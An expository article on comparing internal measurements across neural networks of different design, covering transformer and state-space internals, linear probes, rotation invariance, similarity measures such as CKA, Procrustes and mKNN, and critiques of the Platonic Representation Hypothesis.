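# Comparing internal measurements across AI systems of different design

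## What can be measured inside a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that determine those steps are called weights, and there are often billions of them. A training algorithm sets the weights by small repeated adjustments until the outputs fit the training data. Because the weights were not chosen by hand, nobody can look up what an intermediate result stands for. But anyone who has the weights can record every intermediate result while the network runs, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what these results mean.

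Researchers have mostly measured the inside of one network at a time. Comparing networks is harder, because nothing in training makes the 17th number in the 20th layer of one model correspond to the number in the same position in another.

### One token through a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, the last token of "The capital of France is" is "is". The model looks up this token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each vocabulary entry. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. The length of this vector is the model's width. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) covers models with widths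 from 3,584, in the smallest Qwen model, to 5,120, in the two largest. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096.

Each layer then makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from attention, the only step that moves information between tokens. For the token "is", the model scores every token up to that point, turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, and uses them to average vectors computed from those tokens' streams. Several attention heads do this side by side, each with its own weights. In this way something about "France" can reach the position of "is". The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time: it multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number (these are the neurons), and multiplies back down to the model's width. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large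 Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer l as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention)ₗ + (feed-forward)ₗ

where h is the residual stream. After the last layer the model normalises h and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score per vocabulary entry. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If training went well, "Paris" gets most of the probability.

An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given input or token. In work on transformers, the word usually means the residual stream after some layer, which is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is an appealing place to measure because whatever one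 layer passes to a later one has to go through it.

### Other designs

Attention is expensive on long texts, because the model has to keep vectors for every past token in a cache that grows with the text. A state-space model (SSM), of which Mamba is the best-known family, replaces attention with a recurrent state of fixed size. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write one step of it as

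sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ  and  yₜ = Cₜsₜ + Dₜxₜ

Here x is the block's input at token t, s is the state, and y is the output. A determines how much of the old state is kept, B determines what the current token adds to it, C determines what the block reads from the state, and D provides a direct path from input to output. The model never goes back to earlier tokens, so any information it uses from them later must fit in s.

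A Mamba block adds its output to a residual stream, as a transformer layer does. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compare the two designs at this stream, which they treat as the same place in both. Every Mamba layer can be measured at two points: the residual stream, which belongs to the current token, and a state that compresses the whole text up to that token.

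Hybrid models combine attention with state space models (SSMs). *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (Mitra, Karami and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sequential hybrids such as Zamba2, which alternate attention and SSM layers, from parallel ones such as Falcon-H1, which run both inside a single layer. A mixture-of-experts model instead replaces the feed-forward block with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The Nemotron-3.5 model in Wang and Reid's study combines SSM (Mamba-2), attention and expert layers, and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

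Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, have no tokens. Small filters slide over the image and map where a pattern occurs, and the next layer's filters slide over those maps. An activation is a grid of positions with many channels at each. A classifier outputs one probability per class, such as ten for handwritten digits. Residual networks, a common variant, have an additive path through their layers, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note that non-linear functions sit on that path or at its access points, so it is not the plain running sum that a transformer has.

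### What there is to read

| Quantity | What it is | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Vectors computed at a layer | Every design |
| Output entropy | How spread out the output probabilities are | Every design that outputs probabilities |
| Attention weights | How much each token draws on each earlier one | Transformers, and the attention layers of hybrids |
| Recurrent state | Fixed-size summary of the text so far | SSMs, and the SSM layers of hybrids |
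| Expert routing | Which experts the router picks for a token | Mixture-of-experts models only |

Activations are the obvious thing to compare across networks, but it matters where they are recorded. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, call for a cut through the network that completely separates input from output, so that everything downstream depends only on the activations at the cut. In a network with residual connections, this means recording after the addition. In a transformer, it means taking the vectors of all tokens at a layer, since later attention can draw on any of them. Most studies record one token's vector, or an average over several, and so capture only part of what the model carries forward.

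Output entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. It is near zero when one continuation dominates and high when many are about equally likely. It can be measured in almost every system, but equal entropies need not mean equal uncertainty about what comes next when two models have different vocabularies, because they spread their probability over different sets of word pieces.

The remaining rows have gaps that no analysis can fill. A pure Mamba model has no attention weights to report. Hybrids pose a different problem because they store memory in two places, the SSM state and the attention cache. Wang and Reid read Nemotron's residual stream and SSM state but not its attention cache, and they call that readout incomplete.

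### Probes and features

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on a network's activations while the network stays frozen. Suppose an auditor wants to detect harmful requests. She runs a few hundred labelled prompts through the model, saves the activation x at one layer for each, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w · x + b is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Most probes are linear, like this one. A linear probe's score depends only on the component of x along w, so x can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the score.

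The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC (AUC in some papers), the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect probe gets 100%, random guessing gets 50%, and a probe well below 50% tends to score negative cases above positive ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can keep a high AUROC on a new model even though all its scores have moved past the alarm threshold set on the old one.

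A high AUROC also doesn't establish that the network computed anything beyond what can be read from the prompt's text. Tsatsos compared probes for harmful requests with a classifier that used only that text. On XSTest, a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a second set the difference ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, so at the low end the probe added little to what the text alone provided.

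A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to a recognisable property of the input. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. The network generated positive text when the researchers held that neuron at one, and negative text when they held it at zero. Usually, a feature's direction involves many neurons. One common way to find such directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder needs no labels from a person, but someone then has to work out what each dictionary entry responds to.

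### Why coordinates do not line up

The auditor cannot compute her probe's score on a different model of width 3,584, because her vector w has 4,096 entries. Models of the same width can also differ in depth. The 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Mamba-1 and Pythia (a family of openly released transformers) in Wang and Reid's study both have width 2,560, but Mamba-1 has 64 blocks and Pythia has 32. Researchers therefore often compare layers at the same relative depth. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, for example, compare layer 24 of one Mamba model with layer 12 of a Pythia model, each halfway through. This is a convention and does not guarantee that the two layers do the same work.

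Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause a third mismatch. If one model represents a word as a single token and another splits it into three, their activations can't be paired token by token. For this reason, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz chose model pairs that share a tokenizer. Studies of models with different tokenizers can instead compare one vector per text, such as the average of its token activations.

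Internal measurements from two models would not be directly comparable even if the models had the same width, depth and tokenizer. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes transfer unreliably between the raw coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, although both models have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The basic obstacle is that the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary.

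Two hypothetical tiny models, A and B, process the same four sentences. The first coordinate of A's activations happens to encode the sentence's language, and the second encodes whether the sentence is a question. B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

| Sentence | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| French question | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| French statement | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
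| English question | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| English statement | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

The distances between sentences are the same in both models. The two French sentences are 2 apart, the two questions are 4 apart, and the French question and the English statement are √20, about 4.47, apart. A probe trained to detect French in the first model can use the first coordinate alone. French sentences score 2 and English ones −2, so the AUROC is 100%. When the same probe is applied to the second model, the French sentences score −1 and 1, as do the English ones, and the AUROC is 50%. The probe now detects statements perfectly, and an auditor without labels for the second model could not tell that it no longer detects French. The second coordinate still holds all the information about French, and rotating the probe along with the activations would recover it.

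A real transformer permits this kind of rotation because its layers access the stream only through matrices. The outputs stay the same if the stream is rotated and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested random rotations on a trained model, after replacing its normalisation step with one that does not depend on the axes. On average, the rotations made the model worse by a tiny amount, much less than the differences between models trained from different random starting points.

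For models as released, somewhat fewer changes of coordinates leave the function exactly unchanged. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) works out which ones do for the normalisation used in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, which multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. With those gains left in place, one can reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, so coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes exactly the same function. Folding the gains into the neighbouring matrices makes full rotations possible again. One can reorder feed-forward neurons but not blend them, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

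In trained models, large values are not spread evenly across the axes, as would be expected if the axes were wholly arbitrary. In the 200-million-parameter model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah examined, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Training therefore makes the axes different from other directions, but that alone gives no reason to expect two models to put the same content on the same axis.

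### How independent are two models?

Reports that "independently trained" models resemble each other can mean different things, depending on how independent the models are. Models are least independent when one was made from the other. Tsatsos compared four base models with two successors each, which developers had made by further training. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by only 17 to 35 degrees (unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are close to 90 degrees apart), and probes made for the base models still worked on the successors.

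The mildest form of independence between two networks is a different random seed, which means they share a design and training data but start from different random weights. Even this changes their internal coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model and found that the rotation between any two looked random. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed and applied to another did worse at most layers than always guessing the average activation. After one fitted rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The firing patterns of individual dictionary entries still correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 across seeds after the rotation, so rotation does not account for the whole difference. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher on models of at most 71 million parameters, and McCann lists a test above 10 billion parameters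 as still open.

Models of different sizes from the same developer differ in width and depth but often share a tokenizer and training data. Models from different laboratories usually differ in training recipe and part of their data, but may share an architecture, as with Llama and Mistral. The cleanest comparisons across architectures tend to hold other things fixed, which limits how different the models are. Pythia and the original Mamba models, for example, share a tokenizer, and their developers trained both on the Pile, a public text collection. Wang and Reid, whose models also differ in size, training and tokenizer, warn that differences between them cannot be attributed to architecture. Models trained on separate data are probably the rarest, at least among large language models, since nearly every developer draws on the public web.

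Models may resemble each other because they have all learned the structure of the same world, or because they were trained on much of the same data. Errors are a useful check on the first explanation, because the structure of the world can explain why models agree on right answers but not why they agree on wrong ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and lists overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same provider or architecture make more similar errors, and that more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when they differ in both. For small models on estimation puzzles, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language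 Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.59, which makes thirty different models worth fewer than two independent ones. It also cautions that mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, which applies to all these figures. These correlations are between outputs, so they make a common source plausible for internal similarity too, but don't demonstrate one.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, creates a more direct link. The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models in Tsatsos's study started from Qwen and Llama bases, which come from different companies, but both groups were then trained on 800,000 examples curated with the same teacher. Distillation can also link models with different architectures, since a recurrent or hybrid student can learn from a transformer teacher. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) covers distillation into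 one such family.

Two networks can also look alike because of structure already in their input. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of relations such as country and capital. If a probe for capitals works on two networks, both may just have passed this structure along. The task can also make networks alike, since any network that has to output a sentiment label will carry information about sentiment somewhere inside. To find out whether a network has contributed anything, Li and colleagues suggest replacing its early layers with a random function and training the probe again. If the probe does about as well on the random version, its success on two real models is weak evidence that they learned the same thing.

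## How is the similarity of two networks' activations scored?

To compare two networks, a researcher runs both on the same n inputs and records one activation vector per input at a chosen layer of each. This gives two tables, X with n rows and p columns and Y with n rows and q columns, where p and q are the widths of the layers. For 1,000 sentences, Llama-3.1-8B gives a 1,000 by 4,096 table, and a Qwen model of width 3,584 gives a 1,000 by 3,584 table. Matching rows come from the same sentence, but the researcher doesn't know which columns correspond, or whether any do. A similarity measure has to reduce X and Y to one number without that information.

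There are dozens of ways to do this. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define 53 measures, some for activations and some for outputs, and sort those for activations by their invariances, meaning the changes to a table that leave the score as it was. Four kinds of change matter most here:

- reordering the columns
- rotating the activations (reflections count as rotations)
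- multiplying every number by the same positive constant
- applying any invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions and shrink others

Choosing an invariance means deciding which differences between two networks' activations to ignore. The two tiny models in the previous section, one a 90-degree rotation of the other, get a perfect score on the rotation-invariant form of every measure defined below. Yet the probe for French that worked on one model fell to chance accuracy on the other.

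### The measures and what they ignore

In the formulas below, X and Y are centred, so every column has a mean of zero.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

ρ₁ = max over w and v of corr(Xw, Yv)

CCA then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The usual score is the mean of all these correlations. The weights can undo any invertible linear map, so none of the four changes affects the score. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes the dispute over whether that is desirable. Raghu and colleagues argued that it is, because the next linear layer could reverse any such map without changing the network's behaviour. Kornblith and colleagues replied that these maps do affect training, and that the score is uninformative when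 a layer has more columns than there are inputs. With 4,096 columns and 1,000 sentences, some weighted sum of the columns can normally reproduce any pattern over the sentences, so mean CCA would be 1 for Llama and Qwen whatever they had learned.

Singular value CCA (SVCCA) partly fixes this problem. It first reduces each table to its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, keeping enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. It then runs CCA on those components. Rotating the activations or scaling them all equally still doesn't change the score, but other linear maps can, because stretching a minor direction can make it one of the components that are kept.

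Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and avoids columns altogether. For each model it builds an n × n matrix of the distances (or similarities) between every two inputs. It then correlates the entries below the diagonal of the two matrices:

RSA(X, Y) = Spearman(lower(S_X), lower(S_Y))

Spearman's correlation uses only the rank order of the entries in the two models' dissimilarity matrices. Which changes to the activations leave the score unchanged depends on how one compares inputs within a model. Rotating the activations does not change the Euclidean distances between inputs, and rescaling those distances does not change their order. The original version of representational similarity analysis, by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, instead used the Pearson correlation between two inputs' activations, which a rotation can change.

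Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares all pairs of inputs, using dot products:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that CKA does not change under rotation or overall scaling but, unlike CCA, does change under a general invertible map. Other kernels (rules for scoring the similarity of two inputs) can replace the dot product, but almost everyone uses the dot product, which is the linear kernel. When there are fewer inputs than columns, the plain formula is biased and a corrected estimator is preferable.

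Procrustes distance rotates one table onto the other as closely as possible and reports what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖₊)

where ‖·‖₊ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The second form also works when the widths differ. Zero means a perfect fit. The distance grows with the size of the activations, so researchers often divide each table by its norm first, and the squared distance then lies between 0 and 2.

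Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) takes each input, lists its k nearest neighbours in each model, and averages the share that the two lists have in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

k-NN Jaccard similarity is similar to mKNN, but it divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs across both lists instead of by k. If each list has two entries and they share one, mKNN is 1/2 and Jaccard is 1/3, so researchers who report "neighbour overlap" need to specify which measure they used.

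| Measure | Reordering | Rotation | Overall scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Procrustes distance | unchanged | unchanged | changes, unless normalised | changes |
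| mKNN (cosine or Euclidean) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared three ways of mapping one network's activations onto another's, using four convolutional image networks: an unrestricted linear map, a rotation, and a pairing of individual units. It scored each by correlating the mapped activations with the target's. Unrestricted maps did only slightly better than rotations, so allowing stretching added little. Pairing units did worse, though still well above chance. For two ResNet-18 networks trained from different seeds, applying a random rotation to one network before pairing lowered the scores from a range of 0.20 to 0.72 across layers to a range of 0.15 to 0.58. Individual units in these networks therefore correspond to some extent, which the measures in the table cannot detect because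 they ignore rotations. There is less reason to expect such correspondence in a transformer's residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary.

### Six inputs, two verdicts

Suppose two models each have a single coordinate and process the same six inputs.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

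Both models arrange the inputs in the same three tight pairs. Inputs 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours, as are inputs 3 and 4, and inputs 5 and 6. With k = 1, mKNN is therefore exactly 1.

Linear CKA first subtracts the mean, 10.5, from every value. The squares of the centred values sum to 401.5 in each model, and the products of the two models' centred values sum to 201.5. Because each model has only one column, CKA equals the squared correlation, (201.5/401.5)², or about 0.25. The models have the same pairs in different places, and most of the variance comes from where the pairs are.

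The other global measures agree with CKA. Mean CCA is 0.50, RSA with Euclidean distances is 0.32, and the squared Procrustes distance after normalising is 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 2. mKNN falls to 0.5 at k = 2, because the second neighbour has to come from another pair. At k = 5 it would be 1 for any two models, because every other input would be a neighbour.

CKA can also be a local measure. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, which counts only nearby inputs as similar, CKA for the six inputs is nearly 1. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) uses CKA with a linear kernel as its global measure and CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel as its local measure.

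Both answers are correct, and which one matters depends on how the models will be used. Suppose inputs 5 and 6 are harmful. A linear probe can separate them from the rest with a single threshold at 15 in model A, but no single threshold works in model B, where they fall between the other inputs. A classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest neighbour would work in both models. An auditor who relied on the mKNN of 1 would be right to expect the nearest-neighbour classifier to work in both, but wrong to expect the same of the linear probe.

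A single input can change CKA substantially. In the same example, adding a seventh input that lands at 100 in both models raises CKA from 0.25 to 0.95, although the first six are unchanged, because the seventh now accounts for most of the variance. mKNN at k = 1 drops to 0.86, since the seventh input's nearest neighbour is input 6 in one model and input 4 in the other. Klabunde and colleagues list this sensitivity to single inputs as a known weakness of CKA, and a worrying one if similarity scores are to be used as legal evidence that one company has copied another's model.

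Dominant directions cause similar trouble. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, work through the case of two tables that share their principal directions and differ only in how far the activations spread along each. If those spreads (singular values) are aᵢ and bᵢ, then

CKA = Σ aᵢ²bᵢ² / √(Σ aᵢ⁴ · Σ bᵢ⁴)

The fourth powers in CKA let the largest directions dominate the score. For example, one model might have a spread of 10 along one direction and 2 along each of twenty others, which together hold 44% of the variance. In a second model, those twenty directions have a spread of only 0.2 each and together hold less than 1%. CKA between the two is still 0.985. Mean CCA is exactly 1 because it ignores stretching. The squared Procrustes distance, after normalising, is 0.40, which clearly reflects the difference.

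The extreme coordinates that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found in their transformer suggest that real language models are lopsided in this way. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes a fix for the older language model BERT, which is to rescale every column to zero mean and unit variance before making any comparison. This brought the cosine similarities between words closer to human judgements of similarity. But rescaling column by column depends on the axes, so it makes a rotation-invariant score sensitive to rotation.

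### Testing the measures

Arguments about invariance have limits, so researchers have also tested the measures on networks for which they had some independent idea of the right answer. Ding and colleagues began by requiring that a measure give a small distance between corresponding layers of networks that differ only in their random seed, and a large distance when somebody removes information that a network needs.

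For the first, they compared pairs of BERT models trained from different seeds. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a variant that weights correlations by how much of the activations they account for, failed badly, putting layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model, and Procrustes distance could separate layers once they were four or five apart.

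For the second, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and noted when each measure's distance from the original exceeded its distance between two models trained from different seeds. PWCCA passed that threshold after about 55% of the components were deleted, when the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 75%. Procrustes passed it at about 85%, with the probe at 70%. CKA passed it only at 97%, with the probe at 63%, where guessing gets 50%. CKA responds so late because its fourth powers give the small components very little weight.

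Ding and colleagues then used a general procedure instead of intuition. They took a collection of networks or layers, chose the one with the best accuracy on some task as a reference, and checked whether those farther from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The rank correlations for language models were as follows (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation).

| What varies | Behaviour compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
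|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe accuracy, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe accuracy, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

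Procrustes is the most consistent measure, never far behind the best one. The bottom two rows seem more important than the ranking, though. The activations came from ordinary sentences but the accuracies came from deliberately unusual ones, and none of the measures predicted well which models would fail on the unusual sentences. On image networks, the correlation between distance and accuracy on corrupted images was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA.

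Three years later, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *ReSi*, putting 24 measures through six tests on 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of the tests resemble those of Ding and colleagues and check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. A third checks whether layers further apart in a network score as less similar. For the other three, the researchers trained groups of networks that ought to differ, so a good measure should score two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. Depending on the test, the groups differed in how many of their training labels were random, how much the training data had been altered for variety, or how reliably an artificial clue planted in the data (a shortcut) gave away the label.

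No measure was best overall. Linear CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best on images, although it is rarely used. The results also depended on how the tables were prepared. On BERT models trained with random labels, Procrustes distance separated the groups with a score of 0.49 (1 is perfect separation) when the researchers normalised the tables and 0.86 when they only centred them.

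The shortcut test perhaps comes closest to what a safety auditor would want from a similarity score, which is a sign that two models reach their answers in different ways. On ResNet-18, an image network, many measures scored perfectly, including CKA. On BERT, a language model, CKA scored 0.38, and the best of the 24 measures reached only 0.64. CKA is therefore poor at detecting whether two language models rely on the same clues, even though it ranks first for language overall.

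Both studies mostly compare networks of one design that differ in seed or training, and *ReSi* looks only at the last hidden layer. An earlier test by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, which *ReSi* describes, mixed architectures, but it rewarded measures for telling the architecture families apart. None of these tests establishes that a high score between a transformer and a Mamba model, for example, is correct, because nobody has an independent answer to check it against. A score such as 0.6 is also hard to interpret on its own, because the score that unrelated activations would get depends on the measure, the layer widths and the number of inputs.

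### Scoring one input at a time

Each of these measures produces one number for a whole set of inputs, and that number may change with a different set. Kapoor and colleagues tested pairs of networks that differed only in their seeds on 17 sets of unusual images. The early layers stayed closely aligned, while the deeper layers diverged more the further the images were from the training data. A single score also doesn't show which inputs two models agree on. In the six-input example, laying model B over model A shows that the models coincide on inputs 1 and 2 and are 10 apart on each of the other four.

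Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, do this for many models together. (A barycentre is a centre of mass, here an average of the models' tables.) Their method has two phases. The first fits a rotation for each model, using a set of training inputs:

1. Pad the narrower tables with columns of zeros until all have the width of the widest.
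2. Average the tables to get a first template.
3. Rotate each model's table to fit the template as closely as possible, which is the Procrustes problem again.
4. Average the rotated tables to get a new template, and repeat from step 3 until it stops changing.

In the second phase, the rotations stay fixed. Each model processes new inputs, and its rotation maps the activations into the shared space. An input's consistency score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors that each pair of models produces for it. Because the rotations are fixed, the score depends on the training inputs and the models in the pool, but not on the other test inputs. An earlier method, pointwise normalised kernel alignment, also scores single inputs, but it locates each one relative to all the others in the test set and compares only two models at a time.

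Saha and colleagues tested the shared space by taking an input's vector from one model and finding the nearest vector from another. For 21 image networks and 5,000 new images, the nearest vector belonged to the same image 64% to 87% of the time, compared with 1 in 5,000 by chance. For 12 language models and 300 new sentences, the range was 55% to 97%. These rates are high, but retrieval only requires the right match to be nearer than the wrong ones. Llama3-8b scored 97% even though its coordinates in the shared space had an average correlation of only 0.52 with those of the other models. That average may understate the agreement, since it gives minor, noisy coordinates the same weight as major ones. Still, considerable differences between the models evidently remain after rotation.

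The images with the highest consistency were clear, typical examples of their category, and those with the lowest were cluttered or ambiguous. Models also tended to give the same label to images that they represented alike. Among the sentences, which were all six words long, the models agreed most on plain descriptions of everyday scenes and least on technical statements, fragments and stray text from web pages. Predictable sentences scored higher even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and meaning, though the partial correlation was modest, at 0.19.

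The pattern held across quite different pools of image networks. When convolutional networks disagreed with one another about an image, transformers tended to as well. Scores from untrained image networks were largely unrelated to those from trained ones, which suggests that training creates the pattern, at least for images. For text, a weak trace of it was present before training. The pattern doesn't seem to be a property of the images alone, because when Saha and colleagues applied the method to brain scans of four people, the brains mostly agreed on different images than the networks did.

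They also aligned image models with language models, using 800 photographs and their captions. Given a new caption, the aligned models picked the right photograph out of 200 in 54.0% of cases, compared with 52.5% for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on paired images and text. Given a photograph, CLIP picked the right caption in 58.0% of cases and the aligned models in 41.5%.

The work is a preprint from February 2026. Khosla also co-wrote the study by Kapoor and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence that similarity scores should ignore rotation. All the language models in the main comparison are transformers. The low end of the ranking may be the useful part for an auditor. If even models that share a design represent unusual sentences differently, a comparison that uses only everyday sentences will make models look more alike than they are.

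## Do more capable networks come to represent things alike?

If networks grow more alike as they improve, comparing their internal measurements should get easier with each generation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, training data and objectives are converging, as they improve, towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for real things. On this view, a photograph and its caption are both shadows of the same event, and a good enough model of either would recover the structure behind them.

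The main evidence compares image networks with language models. Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through an image network and their captions through a language model, as described in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). They measured neighbour overlap with mKNN at k = 10 and reported the score for the best-matching pair of layers. Better language models shared more neighbours with the image networks. CKA showed only a weak trend, so the argument depends mostly on mKNN.

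Huh and colleagues also gave reasons to expect convergence. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) picks out larger models, a broader range of training tasks, and training on several kinds of data at once. The reasoning for more tasks is that a network that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its inputs than a network that does one.

There is a mathematical argument too, about an idealised contrastive learner, which is a model trained to give similar vectors to observations that tend to occur together. Its similarities end up matching, apart from a constant, the pointwise mutual information of two observations a and b:

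PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The pointwise mutual information of two events a and b is high when they occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose every event in the world produces exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events produce the same photograph or the same caption. Then the probabilities of occurring together are the same for photographs as for captions, and a learner trained on either ends up with the same distances between events.

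Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, and one caption can fit thousands of photographs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) criticises the one-to-one assumption in this step of the argument, and adds that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also finds no consensus on what the shared object would be, and doubts that model capacity alone can explain the similarity, because activations depend on the inputs as well as on the model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic worry that some of the reported similarity may be spurious correlation. This can be checked by working out how similar two unrelated models would look.

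### Wide models look alike by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, did this in a peer-reviewed paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Suppose the activations of two models are nothing but independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. Let X have dₓ columns and Y have d_y. After centring, CKA depends on the cross-covariance matrix

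C = XᵀY / (n − 1)

Each entry of C is zero on average, because positive and negative products cancel. But CKA squares the entries, and squares can't cancel. The sum of products behind each entry has variance n − 1 after centring, and dividing by (n − 1)² leaves an expected square of 1/(n − 1). C has dₓd_y entries, so

E‖C‖² = dₓd_y / (n − 1)

The denominator of CKA contains the same kind of sum for each model paired with itself. If both models have width d, each covariance matrix has d diagonal entries close to 1 and about d² other entries whose squares average roughly 1/n. Its squared norm is therefore about d + d²/n, and

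chance CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

For a width of 4,096 and 1,024 inputs this gives 0.8, which most readers would take for strong similarity.

mKNN behaves quite differently. Each model picks k neighbours for an input from the n − 1 others. If the models are unrelated, each of the second model's picks has a chance of k/(n − 1) of being on the first model's list, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1) whatever the width.

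| Inputs | Chance CKA, width 768 | Chance CKA, width 4,096 | Chance mKNN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.0010 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

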